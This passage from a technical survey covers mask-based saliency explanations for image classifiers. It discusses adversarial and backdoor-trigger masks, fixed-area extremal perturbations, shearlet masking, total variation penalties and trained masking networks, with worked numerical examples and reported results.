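To check these eight masks, Huang and colleagues kept only the part of the trigger that each mask had marked, about 40% of the picture, and restored the clean pixels elsewhere. They then poisoned new training data with the reduced triggers. The full triggers worked about as well on networks trained with this data as on the original networks, and in three cases slightly better. The marked part was therefore enough to plant the backdoor. This is strong evidence that the masks had found an effective part of the trigger, though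 it doesn't prove that the original networks ignored the rest.

Mask size was also a good way to detect triggered pictures. Across 12 attacks, three datasets and six network architectures, a randomly chosen triggered picture had a smaller mask than a randomly chosen clean one an average of 96.45% of the time on training data and 94.90% on test data. Guessing would rank such pairs correctly 50% of the time, and the best competing method averaged 84.62% on training data and 82.51% on test data.

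A similar search can find shortcuts that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues applied it to classifiers of celebrity photographs and examined the 0.5% of pictures with the smallest masks. For the gender classifier, an unusually large share of those pictures showed people with blond hair or heavy makeup. Earlier researchers had identified both features as shortcuts in that dataset.

Backdoors are a counterexample to the human standard, which would reject a mask that correctly marks the trigger. The standard of normal use also handles them poorly, because the network's owner may never expect a picture with a trigger, yet the trigger still produces the label in such a picture. A better test for a single picture is whether the marked content was there before masking and affected the output. A planted patch meets both conditions, however small or odd it looks, and so does a single-pixel calcification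 that leads a network to flag a mammogram.

### Checks that do not depend on appearance

A region that is real evidence will often produce the same label in other pictures. Gupta and colleagues test this during their search by filling the hidden pixels from a randomly chosen training picture, so the kept pixels have to produce the label alongside unrelated content. A backdoor patch does so easily. The spoon might not, because a network could treat a spoon as a sign of chocolate sauce only when something brown is beside it. Success in new pictures is therefore more informative than failure.

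A milder check is to change the same picture slightly. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to adversarial pictures. Ordinary attacks kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, but when the attack was designed not to work on other networks, the attacked network returned to the original label 85.7% of the time. Fong and Vedaldi apply the same idea while searching for a mask. They shift the picture by a few pixels relative to the mask so that the result can't depend on exact alignment.

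A mask can also be tested on independently trained networks. If they respond to the same region, the pattern probably comes from the data and not from one network's weights. If they do not, the region may still be evidence of how the original network works. For example, a network trained on clean data would not respond to a backdoor patch, although the patch fully explains the poisoned network's output. The low scores of other networks on ResNet18's subsets are therefore ambiguous, because ResNet18 may have a flaw or may use one of many valid patterns.

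Changing the fill tests whether the effect comes from the region or from what replaced it. Rong and colleagues found that a small network could identify pixels replaced with a flat colour almost without error. They then estimated each missing pixel from its eight neighbours instead, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, and added a little noise. This made the mask much harder to detect.

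The new fill also made Rong and colleagues' tests more consistent. They ranked eight heat-map methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with the flat fill and 0.61 with the new one. Recent papers still address leakage through the shape of the removed region. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes Rong and colleagues' test specifically to reduce it, and *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids it altogether by choosing which patches to delete without regard to the picture or its label.

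Backdoors allow a cleaner replacement because the experimenter has the same picture without the trigger. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) grades each explanation by restoring the clean pixels in the region it marks. These pixels add nothing foreign to the picture, and if the region contains the trigger, restoring the clean pixels should remove the attacker's label. An ordinary photograph has no such clean version, so any fill is a guess at what the picture would look like without the region's contents.

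## Size and sharpness

Most of the checks just described apply to a finished mask. Limits on size and sharpness apply during the search, penalizing some masks and ruling out others.

### Why the area weight is hard to set

In the deletion objective, a mask that hides $k$ pixels can improve on the untouched picture only if its area penalty, $\lambda k$, is less than the original score, $f_c(x)$. This limit on the mask's area doesn't depend on the size of the object. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a score of 0.93, the mask must hide fewer than 9,300 pixels, or 18.5% of a 224 by 224 picture. With the same $\lambda$ and a score of 0.11, it must hide fewer than 1,100 pixels, or 2.2%.

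Researchers therefore often adjust the weight for each picture. Wagner and colleagues try up to 13 values between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-10}$, and for a deletion mask they stop when the classifier's answer changes. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a small network from scratch for each picture to produce the mask. In five of its examples, the area weight ranges from 5.3 for a jackfruit to 80 for a window shade. A small mask may then mean that the classifier needed little evidence, or only that the weight was high.

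Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the class score, the area and the smoothness of the mask have no common unit. Different weights on these three terms give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

Some areas also can't be obtained at any weight. Suppose the best preservation mask that keeps 10% of a picture scores 0.20, the best one that keeps 20% scores 0.90, and the empty mask, which hides the whole picture, scores 0. If each percentage point of area subtracts $w$ from the score, the 10% mask beats the empty mask only when $w$ is below 0.02, and beats the 20% mask only when $w$ is above 0.07. No weight meets both conditions, so the researcher never sees the 10% mask. As the weight rises, the best of these masks jumps from keeping 20% of the picture to keeping nothing.

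### Fixing the area instead

Fong and her colleagues remove the trade-off by choosing the area in advance. For a picture with $N$ pixels and a target fraction $a$, they look for

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \sum_u m_u = aN} \; s_c(x'),$$

where $s_c$ is the raw class score before the softmax and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. They run a separate search for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the picture. Then they select the smallest area at which the masked image scores at least as high as the complete one:

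$$a^* = \min\{a : s_c(x'_a) \ge s_c(x)\}.$$

An extremal perturbation is the smallest mask in the set that reaches the chosen score, so finding one would show that every smaller mask in the set falls short. In practice, gradient descent can miss the best mask at a given area. If the method returns an area of 20%, this shows only that the search at 10% failed to find a mask that reached the score, and such a mask may still exist.

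To enforce the area, the method sorts all the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a template $r_a$, which consists of $(1-a)N$ zeros followed by $aN$ ones. The penalty is the squared distance between the two lists:

$$R_a(m) = \|\mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a\|^2.$$

For example, if a picture has ten pixels and the target is 20%, a mask that gives every pixel a value of 0.2 has the right total, but its distance from the template is $8 \times 0.2^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.6$. A mask with two ones and eight zeros has a distance of 0, wherever the two ones are. The constraint therefore both fixes the area and pushes the values to 0 or 1.

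The values can be sorted without blocking gradient descent, because the program records which pixel each value came from. Gradient descent raises the highest-ranked values towards 1 and lowers the others towards 0, while the class score influences which pixels rank highest. The penalty has its own weight, which starts at 300 and doubles twice during 1,600 rounds. This weight is much easier to choose than an area weight, since it only has to be large enough for the mask to meet the target almost exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, likewise says that fixing the area removes the sensitivity to $\lambda$.

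### Smooth masks that stay solid

The search adjusts a coarse grid $\bar m$ and enlarges it. An ordinary blur would make the enlarged mask smooth, but it would also weaken it. If a blur gives half its weight to the central value and a quarter to each neighbour, an isolated 1 in a row of zeros becomes 0.5, and the area constraint then pulls against the blur. Fong and colleagues replace the average with a maximum:

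$$m_u = \max_v \; k(u-v)\,\bar m_v.$$

The kernel $k$ equals 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. If it equals 0.5 at each neighbour, an isolated 1 in the mask stays at 1 and its neighbours become 0.5.

This operator has two proven properties. A grid value of 1 always remains 1, and the finished mask never changes more steeply than the kernel does. The second property holds because no grid value exceeds 1, so moving to a nearby pixel changes each product $k(u-v)\,\bar m_v$ by no more than the kernel can change over that distance. The largest product therefore can't change by more either. The program replaces the maximum with an average weighted strongly towards large values, because a true maximum would pass the gradient to only one grid point at a time.

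The resulting masks are solid inside and soft at the border. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi point out in their supplementary materials that the soft border can never exactly match the template of zeros and ones. A longer border leaves a larger mismatch, so the area constraint also favours compact masks.

### Results for extremal perturbations

The main numerical comparison is the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on the named object. An almost binary mask has no single highest point, so Fong and her colleagues added up masks of four different areas and blurred the sum. On 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object, their method scored 88.0% with the VGG16 network. RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, scored 86.9%, and Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from a late layer of the network, scored 86.6%. Always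 pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.6%. With ResNet50, their method scored 88.9%, below the best competitor's 90.7%, and Grad-CAM beat it on the harder COCO photographs with both networks.

The pointing game checks whether a saliency map's highest point falls on the object that people labeled. A smooth patch over the object scores a hit whether or not the classifier used the object, so its scores are weak evidence of whether a mask is adversarial.

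Fong and her colleagues also checked whether larger masks gave higher scores, up to the area $a^*$. This held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that networks usually accumulate evidence steadily as more of the image is revealed. But a search for an adversarial pattern would also tend to do better with more pixels, so the result is compatible with both kinds of mask.

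A comparison with the 2017 method is more favourable to the fixed area. Fong and colleagues set the two methods' masks side by side for 60 photographs, and some of the 2017 masks were speckled or missed the object entirely. They think the trade-off between the area and smoothness penalties is probably part of the cause. This comparison is less controlled, however, because the methods used different networks, each chosen to suit the method.

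Extremal perturbations remain a strong baseline. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025), which proposes drawing the mask as a closed contour instead, tested five methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. With an ordinary ResNet-50, extremal perturbations came first on all five measures. They led most methods by a wide margin on agreement with the object's outline, but on faithfulness, which measures whether removing highly marked regions lowers the prediction, they scored 0.091 against 0.090 for a variant of Grad-CAM. On DINO, a network trained without labels, their faithfulness score was −0.052. A mask can evidently be small, solid and on the object while its values give little information about how the prediction will change.

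### What the area penalty cannot see

The ordinary area penalty adds up mask values, so it can't distinguish a few hidden pixels from many slightly faded ones. Consider a mask that alternates between 1 and 0.98 like a checkerboard. In a 224 by 224 picture, it fades 25,088 pixels by 0.02 each, which costs

$$25{,}088 \times 0.02 \approx 502$$

units before multiplication by $\lambda$. Completely hiding 502 pixels, a block of about 22 by 23, costs the same. A person would notice the block but not the checkerboard. Where the fill differs from the picture by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, a mask value of 0.98 moves a pixel by 0.007, the same step that turned the panda into a gibbon.

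A regular checkerboard isn't necessarily a good attack, because it fades pixels regardless of their effect, and the optimiser can choose better ones. In the earlier linear example, replacing any one of about 25,000 pixels lowers the score by 1. Fading all of those pixels by 2% lowers it by about 500, and so does hiding 500 of them completely. The two masks have the same penalty and the same effect, so the objective doesn't favour the visible one. In a real network, the first few percent of fading may have a more than proportional effect, which would make the faint mask the better solution. The nearly invisible mask that Dabkowski and Gal found for the tabby cat shows that a search can produce a faint mask.

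Squaring the hidden amounts before adding them would make the problem worse, because the checkerboard's penalty would be only 10, while the block's would still be 502. The sorted area constraint separates the two. For a target of 502 hidden pixels, the block matches the template exactly, while the checkerboard is at a squared distance of about 492 from it. Total variation also penalises the checkerboard, since every pair of neighbouring values differs a little.

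### Sharp values and sharp edges

A mask is sharp in its values if it almost fully keeps or replaces every pixel, and sharp in space if it changes suddenly at a boundary. An extremal perturbation has sharp values in its interior but a gradual border. The faint checkerboard changes by only 0.02 from one pixel to the next.

Godi, Carletti and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries*, make the values sharp by adding a penalty on everything between 0 and 1:

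$$\lambda_3 \sum_u m_u(1-m_u).$$

The penalty on in-between values is 0 for a pixel at 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, for a pixel at 0.5. Each faded pixel of the checkerboard adds only 0.0196, but together they add about 492, while a solid block adds 0. Godi and his colleagues use a weight of 0.01 for area and 2 for in-between values, which makes the total penalty from the two terms about 5 for the block and about 988 for the checkerboard.

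This penalty pushes values above 0.5 towards 1 and values below 0.5 towards 0. If it applied from the start to a mask full of ones, it would tend to keep every pixel at 1. Godi and his colleagues therefore run 300 rounds without it to find a rough mask, then 150 rounds with it. A pixel that has only faded to 0.98 by the time the penalty starts will usually return to 1.

Godi and his colleagues measured how far each mask lowered the class score on photographs from 18 ImageNet classes. The sharp masks lowered it by 99.96% on average and the original smooth masks by 99.74%. Thresholding each smooth mask to cover the same area as the corresponding sharp mask reduced the drop to 97.70%. Pushing the values to 0 or 1 during the search therefore worked better than rounding them afterwards, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the new penalty from that of total variation, whose weight the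 researchers raised from 0.0001 to 1 at the same time. All three figures are also close to the maximum, and an adversarial mask would do equally well on this test.

Their other results are better evidence that the masks mark real content. They grouped similar regions from different pictures of the same class, and people shown the five groups for "robin" most often named them head, body, legs, wings and tail. An artefact of a single picture would be unlikely to recur across several. However, the procedure discards groups whose members don't resemble one another enough, which would remove many artefacts before anyone saw them.

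Sharp values create a new problem by adding edges at the mask's boundary. If a patch of sky has a brightness of 200 and the fill has a brightness of 120, a mask that jumps from 1 to 0 adds a step of 80 to a surface that had no edge. The 0.98 mask would add a step of only 1.6. Image classifiers respond strongly to edges, so ruling out faint perturbations can leave the search with a more powerful one, an outline whose shape it can adjust. The marks in the sky beside the maypole had sharp edges.

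Suhail and colleagues also penalise in-between mask values. Their mask for a picture of an Entlebucher, a Swiss cattle dog, keeps about 5% of the pixels, yet the classifier's confidence rises from 0.26 for the full picture to 0.53. They attribute the rise to the removal of irrelevant background, which is plausible, but the cut-out's new outline could also contribute. Their method requires the label to stay the same when random noise replaces the hidden pixels. This makes the mask depend less on any one fill, but the boundary between picture and fill doesn't move, so the outline's effect is hard to rule out.

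Softening the boundary weakens the artificial edge, but it also prevents the mask from following a wire fence or a spider's leg. Karimzadeh and colleagues write that the smoothing in extremal perturbations protects against adversarial solutions but reduces fidelity. Two methods try to avoid this loss by preventing artificial features without smoothing the mask.

### Masking shearlets instead of pixels

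Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, mask a different description of the picture. A shearlet is a small, elongated wave pattern with a particular position, size and direction. Any picture is a weighted sum of shearlets, and its weights, or coefficients, are large where a shearlet lines up with an edge. Their method, ShearletX, multiplies each coefficient by a mask value and converts the result back into pixels. With $S$ for the shearlet transform, the explanation is

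$$\hat x = S^{-1}(m \cdot S(x)).$$

The search maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[f_c\big(S^{-1}(m\cdot S(x) + (1-m)\cdot u)\big)\big] - \lambda_1\sum_i m_i - \lambda_2\sum_p |\hat x_p|,$$

where $i$ runs over the coefficients and $p$ over the pixels. The first term keeps the class score high when noise $u$, matched to the picture's own coefficients at each size and direction, replaces what the mask removes. The second limits how many shearlet coefficients the mask keeps. The third limits the total brightness of the explanation, which gets rid of blurry areas that the classifier doesn't need. Nothing in the objective requires a smooth or connected mask.

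A shearlet mask gives the search more freedom than a pixel mask. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 49 shearlet coefficients per pixel for each colour, so even with one mask for all three colours, the search can adjust about 3.2 million values. By the counting argument, this should make adversarial masks easier to find, so the protection has to come from limits on what a shearlet mask can add to a picture.

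Kolek and his colleagues identify explanation artefacts with artificial edges, meaning edges in the masked picture that the original does not have. To define an edge, they use the wavefront set, a list of the points where a picture isn't smooth, together with the directions in which it isn't. Take a small neighbourhood of a point, fade out everything around it with a smooth window $\phi$, and split the result into waves of different frequencies $\xi$. The point is smooth in a given direction if the strength of the waves in and near that direction falls faster than any power of the frequency, so that for every $k$ there is a constant $C_k$ with

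$$|\widehat{\phi x}(\xi)| \le C_k(1+|\xi|)^{-k}.$$

The remaining pairs of point and direction form the wavefront set $\mathrm{WF}(x)$. For a picture made of smooth areas with sharp boundaries, these pairs are exactly the boundary points, each with the boundary's orientation at that point.

Their central theorem is that masking shearlets creates no new edges:

$$\mathrm{WF}(\hat x) \subseteq \mathrm{WF}(x).$$

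The proof uses the fact that, where a picture is smooth in some direction, its shearlet coefficients shrink faster than any power of the shearlet's size as that size goes to zero. Multiplying the coefficients by numbers between 0 and 1 cannot make them larger, so they still shrink at least that fast and the picture stays smooth there in that direction. A pixel mask can break this smoothness, because if it jumps from 1 to 0 in the middle of a clear sky, the masked picture jumps there too.

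The theorem applies to idealised pictures with unlimited resolution, so Kolek and his colleagues also measured artificial edges in ordinary digital ones. Their hallucination score is

$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation but not in the original}}{\text{edge pixels in the original}}.$$

If a photograph has 10,000 edge pixels and its explanation has 2,000 edge pixels where the photograph has none, the score is 0.2. A second score, for conciseness and preciseness, divides the share of the class probability that the explanation keeps by the share of the photograph's information that it keeps. An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 5% of the information scores 18. Information was measured in three ways, one based on entropy and two on the summed size of the pixels or coefficients.

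In a comparison on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 network, pixel masks with no smoothness constraint had extremely high hallucination scores. For one photograph of a barn, such a mask produced an artificial barn. Extremal perturbations with an area fixed at 20% of the picture created almost no artificial edges. ShearletX created somewhat more on average, but its worst cases were far below those of the unsmoothed masks. It also retained the class probability with much less information than extremal perturbations did, on all three measures. The results were similar at areas of 5% and 10% and on a second network.

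The unsmoothed masks had the best entropy-based score for conciseness and preciseness, but such a score easily rewards artefacts. If a mask's own edges form the shape of a barn, it needs to keep very little of the photograph. Kolek and his colleagues disqualify these masks because of their hallucination scores, which measure artificial edges, so the comparison depends on whether such edges are a good measure of artefacts.

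Edges are too narrow a measure in some respects. A faint texture can change a classifier's answer without containing anything an edge detector would report, and the theorem doesn't prevent a mask from weakening some edges and keeping others until the remaining ones form a new shape. In one example, a network had misclassified a picture of clothes hangers as "crab", and ShearletX isolated edges that look like a crab, all of which came from the photograph. This explanation is probably right, because the network had given the same answer for the full picture, but a similar selection of edges might suggest an object that the network had not detected.

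The measure also counts artificial edges that the classifier doesn't respond to. A low hallucination score is therefore good evidence against drawn outlines, a common artefact, but weak evidence against other kinds. ShearletX takes about five times as long as an extremal perturbation.

### Restricting what the network may respond to

Wagner and colleagues leave the mask free and restrict the network's response instead. They treat each unit inside the network as a detector for some feature at some position. If $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on the original picture and $h_i(x')$ its activation on the masked one, they want

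$$0 \le h_i(x') \le h_i(x) \quad \text{if } h_i(x) \ge 0,$$

and the same with the signs reversed if $h_i(x)$ is negative. The masked picture may then contain a feature more weakly than the original did, but it may not strengthen a feature or add a new one.

Enforcing this rule inside the network would change the network being explained, so the method applies it only to the gradient. In each round, the masked picture runs through the unaltered network. The program then works backwards to find how to improve the mask, and it sets the gradient at a unit to zero if that unit's activation is outside the permitted range. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3.0 on the original photograph. If the masked picture produces 2.1, the gradient passes through as usual. If it produces 3.4, the program sets the gradient there to zero, so the search can't improve its objective by pushing the unit further.

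The rule suits masks with fine detail. A mask may have hard edges that activate previously silent edge detectors, but the search gains nothing from exploiting them. The rule also has no weight to set. But it does not guarantee that activations stay within the limits, because a change the search makes for one unit can raise the activation of another.

In their search for the least likely class, Wagner and his colleagues used only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 99.5% confidence. Even so, a photograph may contain a trace of an unlikely class, and they suspect this in the two cases where the search succeeded despite the rule. They therefore repeated the experiment with a grey fill and a completely black picture, which contains no evidence for any object, so whatever the network detects must come from the mask. They tried 998 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes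 on four networks. The search produced every class on every network without the rule, but its success rate with the rule was 0.1% on two networks and zero on the other two.

These are strong results against masks that add features, but a deletion mask can also mislead by removing them. The rule allows any activation to fall, so a mask could still break a spider's leg in a few sensitive places and leave most of the animal visible. The damaged features were in the photograph, but the mask would understate how much of the leg the classifier uses. On the deletion score, where lower is better, Wagner and his colleagues reached 0.064 on both ResNet50 and VGG16, against 0.108 and 0.098 for the best competing method. Adversarial masks also do well on this score, so it is informative only alongside the tests for absent classes.

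Preservation masks for school buses mostly kept the colour yellow, while those for minivans did not consistently keep the car's colour. When Wagner and his colleagues then swapped the colour channels in the original photographs, the classifier still recognised 83.3% of the minivans but only 8.3% of the school buses. This is independent evidence that the classifier relied on colour to recognise school buses, as the masks had indicated, though the sample was small (21 minivans and 42 buses).

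The other result concerns photographs of the retina. They trained a network to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes, computed deletion masks for 89 photographs, and compared the masks with lesions that four experts had marked. When they required an overlap of 50%, the masks detected small red dots, which are lesions only a few pixels wide, with a sensitivity of 86.0%, compared with 50% for an earlier method based on coarse heat maps. The coarse maps did slightly better on the three larger kinds of lesion, for instance 97.2% against 90.5% for haemorrhages. Removing the smoothness constraint therefore helped most with the smallest lesions. Sensitivity doesn't account for marks in healthy tissue, so the comparison doesn't show how many extra regions the masks marked.

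Wagner and his colleagues designed the rule for convolutional networks, but later work has applied it to other kinds. *HyenaPixel* (2024) uses the rule to explain transformers, a newer type of image classifier, and adds noise to the input as a further safeguard. The resulting masks are smoother and denser than those for older networks. In networks that use attention, they also cover areas with little detail, such as the roof of a house.

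## Clustering: penalties and shapes that hold a mask together

Neither the gradient rule nor the shearlet mask prevents a mask from scattering. Most other methods limit scatter directly. Some penalise differences between neighbouring mask values, and others build the mask from parts too coarse or too smooth to form a fine pattern.

### Total variation

Dabkowski and Gal define total variation with squared differences:

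$$\mathrm{TV}(m) = \sum_{(u,v)} (m_u - m_v)^2,$$

where the sum runs over every pair of pixels $u$ and $v$ that touch horizontally or vertically. Inside a region that is fully hidden or fully kept, neighbours are equal and the penalty is zero, so only boundaries cost anything. An isolated hidden pixel differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours and costs 4. A hundred such pixels cost 400. If the same hundred pixels form a 10 by 10 block, only the 40 pairs along its edge differ, and the block costs 40.

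The penalty measures the length of the boundary, which differs from connectedness. A hundred pixels in a single row are as connected as the block, but their penalty is 202 because they differ from the pixels above and below them. A spider's leg or a fence wire therefore has about five times the penalty of a compact patch of the same area.

### Squared or absolute differences

Squaring means that small differences add almost nothing to the penalty. The faint checkerboard of 1 and 0.98 has 99,904 neighbouring pairs, and each pair adds $0.02^2 = 0.0004$, for a total of about 40. The block has the same penalty, so any weight that permits the block also permits the checkerboard. With absolute differences, each pair adds 0.02, which raises the checkerboard's penalty to about 2,000, while the block's stays at 40.

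Squaring the differences in total variation can even push a search towards faint patterns. In the linear example, where each pixel changes the score by 1 in a random direction, hiding 500 well-chosen pixels lowers the score about as much as fading 25,000 by 2%. If the 500 hidden pixels are isolated, their squared penalty is 2,000, while the penalty for the faded pixels is only about 20. With absolute differences, the penalty for the hidden pixels is still 2,000, but the penalty for the faded ones rises to about 1,000.

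Squaring the differences also favours blurred edges. A sudden step from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty. If the mask climbs in ten equal steps of 0.1, the squared differences add up to 0.1, while the absolute differences still add up to 1. This probably accounts for part of Dabkowski and Gal's complaint about optimising a mask for one picture at a time. They found that such a search needs a large penalty to prevent artefacts, and that the resulting masks are blurry and imprecise.

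Fong and Vedaldi cube the differences. At full resolution, this would reduce the checkerboard's penalty to about 0.8, but they apply the penalty to a much coarser grid, where a pixel-sized checkerboard can't exist.

Suhail and colleagues compute total variation from absolute differences, and they compare the effects of the area and total variation penalties on a few example pictures. With neither penalty, the mask kept nearly the whole picture. They report that the area penalty alone often leaves scattered speckles, which adding total variation merges into a solid region. With total variation alone, the mask covered the complete object like a cut-out.

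This ablation consists of pictures without scores and doesn't establish whether the speckles were artefacts or real evidence. Suhail and colleagues include total variation mainly because contiguous masks are easier to read, and they say a minimal mask doesn't strictly need it. In their examples, the total variation weight ranges from 2.7 for a jackfruit to 57 for a basketball.

### Coarse grids

A second technique reduces the number of values the search can adjust. Fong and Vedaldi optimise a grid of 28 by 28 values, enlarge it eight times in each direction and blur the result with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Each of the 784 values then controls a patch of roughly 64 pixels.

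The linear example shows roughly how much this helps. Ignoring the blur, suppose the mask hides 16 whole patches, or 1,024 pixels. The effects of the 64 pixels in a patch mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of $\sqrt{64} = 8$. The best 16 of the 784 patches average about −19 each, so hiding them changes the score by roughly −310. Choosing the same number of pixels individually could change it by about −1,000.

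Hiding the example's object, a block of 25 by 40 pixels, lowers the score by 200. If the grid happens to line up with the object, 15 joined patches cover almost all of it and lower the score by about 190. The 16 scattered patches still lower it more, so the coarse grid isn't enough by itself. But the scattered patches have 512 neighbouring pairs along their edges, while the joined patches have 128. With a penalty of 0.5 per pair, the score change plus the penalty is about −54 for the scattered mask and about −126 for the object's mask, so the object's mask is now the better one in this example.

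Qi and colleagues tested Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method at several resolutions on the VGG19 network. As the grid shrank from 224 by 224 to 14 by 14, the deletion score rose from 0.048 to 0.175 (worse) and the insertion score rose from 0.416 to 0.565 (better). Both changes would be expected if coarse grids prevented adversarial masks, but Qi and colleagues point out that a coarse grid also restores the picture in larger pieces with more of their surroundings, which raises the insertion score even if the mask is no better.

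### Shifts and noise

During the search, Fong and Vedaldi randomly shift the picture by 0 to 3 pixels relative to the mask, a technique known as jitter. A patch over an object still covers most of it after such a shift, but a pattern of single pixels loses much of its effect.

Suppose the picture in the linear example is shifted at random by 0 to 3 pixels across and 0 to 3 pixels down, and each pixel's effect moves with it. There are then 16 equally likely alignments, so the expected effect of masking one position is the average of 16 random pixel effects. Masking the best 1,000 positions changes the score by about −600, compared with −1,000 without jitter. A well-centred mask over the object still covers about 94% of it on average, so its effect shrinks only from −200 to about −187. Jitter weakens the scattered mask far more than the object mask, but the scattered mask still lowers the score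 more.

Qi and colleagues instead add random noise to the picture. Their method calculates gradients at about 20 points on a path between the blurred picture and the masked one, with different noise at each point. At full resolution, leaving out the noise worsened the insertion score from 0.52 to 0.42 and the deletion score from 0.034 to 0.056. At 28 by 28, leaving it out made almost no difference, and they conclude that a low resolution can already prevent adversarial masks. Their results don't support a guarantee, though, because even with noise and total variation, their method usually did badly on pictures that the network had misclassified or classified with a confidence below 0.01.

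### Total variation weighted by image edges

Ordinary total variation treats every boundary alike, whether it follows the outline of a bird or cuts across an empty sky. *iGOS++* replaces it with a version that takes the picture into account. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{BTV}(m) = \sum_u e^{-\nabla x(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta,$$

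where $\nabla x(u)$ is the change in the picture at pixel $u$, $\nabla m(u)$ is the change in the mask, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are settings that the researcher picks. The B stands for "bilateral".

In a flat area, $\nabla x$ is 0 and the exponential is 1, so a mask boundary there gets the full penalty. At an edge where the picture changes by $2\sigma$, the exponential is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, so a boundary there gets almost no penalty. A mask can therefore follow both sides of a thin leg with little penalty. A mask that covers only scattered pieces of the leg has extra boundaries across it, where the colour hardly changes, and each of these gets the full penalty.

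The weighting should work well against marks in a plain sky. It should be less effective in grass, fur or foliage, where the picture has edges nearly everywhere and most mask boundaries receive only a small penalty. It also does little to prevent a pattern that follows a real edge, such as the swirls along the rim of the cup.

At both 28 by 28 and 224 by 224, *iGOS++* raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% compared with the group's previous method. But Khorram and colleagues introduced the edge weighting together with an objective that directly rewards insertion, so we can't tell from this result how much the edge weighting adds on its own.

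### Networks trained to produce masks

Dabkowski and Gal trained a masking network as an alternative to a heavy smoothness penalty. The network outputs masks at a quarter of the picture's width and height and then enlarges them, so it combines a learned restriction with a coarse grid. Its training objective still includes total variation.

A masking network can produce tidy masks that don't explain the label. When Dabkowski and Gal always gave their network the correct class during training, it learned to ignore the class and mask the most prominent object. They corrected this by giving it a false class 30% of the time and penalising the area of any mask it produced for that class.

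Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested which parts of such a system matter. They trained masking networks for ImageNet pictures against either a single fixed classifier or a pool of 30 saved versions of a classifier that they kept training on masked pictures. A pattern that exploits a weakness in one version is less likely to work on the others, and later versions can learn to resist it.

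The main measure was localisation error, the share of pictures in which a box around the mask failed to match the box people had drawn around the object. With a fixed classifier and an objective that used only deletion or only preservation, the error was between 39.7% and 41.2%. The best combination rewarded a confident correct answer on the kept part and maximum uncertainty on the rest. It reduced the error to 35.7% with a fixed classifier and 33.4% with the pool.

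Phang and colleagues tried six weights for total variation, from 0 to 0.05, and kept whichever gave the lowest localisation error. For the two deletion objectives with a fixed classifier, they kept 0.01 and 0.05, the two heaviest. They kept 0 for one of the deletion objectives with the pool, and 0.001 for the best combined objective under both kinds of training. A strong smoothness penalty may therefore partly substitute for a harder test of the mask. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one random search that also varied the area weight.

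Another set of experiments varied which of the classifier's layers the masking network could see. With only the earliest and most detailed layer, the error was 48.2% for the fixed classifier and 71.9% for the pool. With only the last two layers, it was 36.1% and 33.2%. Using only late layers may help because a network that sees only coarse information has difficulty drawing pixel-level patterns, but these layers also contain most of the information about the object's class. Forcing every mask value to 0 or 1 raised the error from 39.4% to 42.9% with the fixed classifier and from 33.6% to 38.1% with the pool.

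Masking was easy to learn. A network trained on ten pictures per class had a localisation error only 0.7 percentage points higher than one trained for the same limited time on the full training set. A simple rule that works across 1,000 classes is less able to produce patterns tailored to one picture. But it could also be a general rule for finding objects, and localisation error doesn't show whether a mask marks the object or the evidence the classifier used.

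Phang and colleagues checked this by randomising the classifier's layers one after another, and the masks changed more and more. The check is weaker for their system than for most others because the masking network takes the classifier's internal activations as input. Scrambling those activations would change the mask even if the masking network only located objects.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that training against a pool of classifiers finds regions that any classifier of this kind might use, and that it may be unsuitable for explaining one particular classifier. If a hospital's network relies on a flaw that no other network shares, this training would tend to leave that flaw out of the explanation.

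### Masks from a coordinate network

Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, train a small network for each picture. An implicit neural representation is a network that takes a position and returns the value there. This one takes a pixel's coordinates and a target area, and returns the mask value. They use the fixed-area objective from extremal perturbations.

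Such a mask has more adjustable numbers than an ordinary one. The network has five hidden layers of 256 units, and the connections between those layers alone have over 260,000 weights, five times the number of pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. So any protection has to come from the kind of function the network learns. Networks of this type tend to learn gradual changes across a picture before fine detail. Byra and Skibbe partly offset this tendency by encoding the coordinates as waves of several frequencies, and then smooth the mask with a filter similar to the one in extremal perturbations.

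One advantage of the coordinate network is that it learns the masks for all areas together, so they grow more gradually as the area increases. Extremal perturbations need a new search for every area, and a 5% mask may lie somewhere quite different from a 10% mask. On 752 ImageNet pictures, an average of 68% of the coordinate network's mask lay on the object, compared with 63% for extremal perturbations. On 2,230 difficult PASCAL VOC pictures, the averages were 44% for the coordinate network and 46% for extremal perturbations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training the network takes about three minutes per picture.

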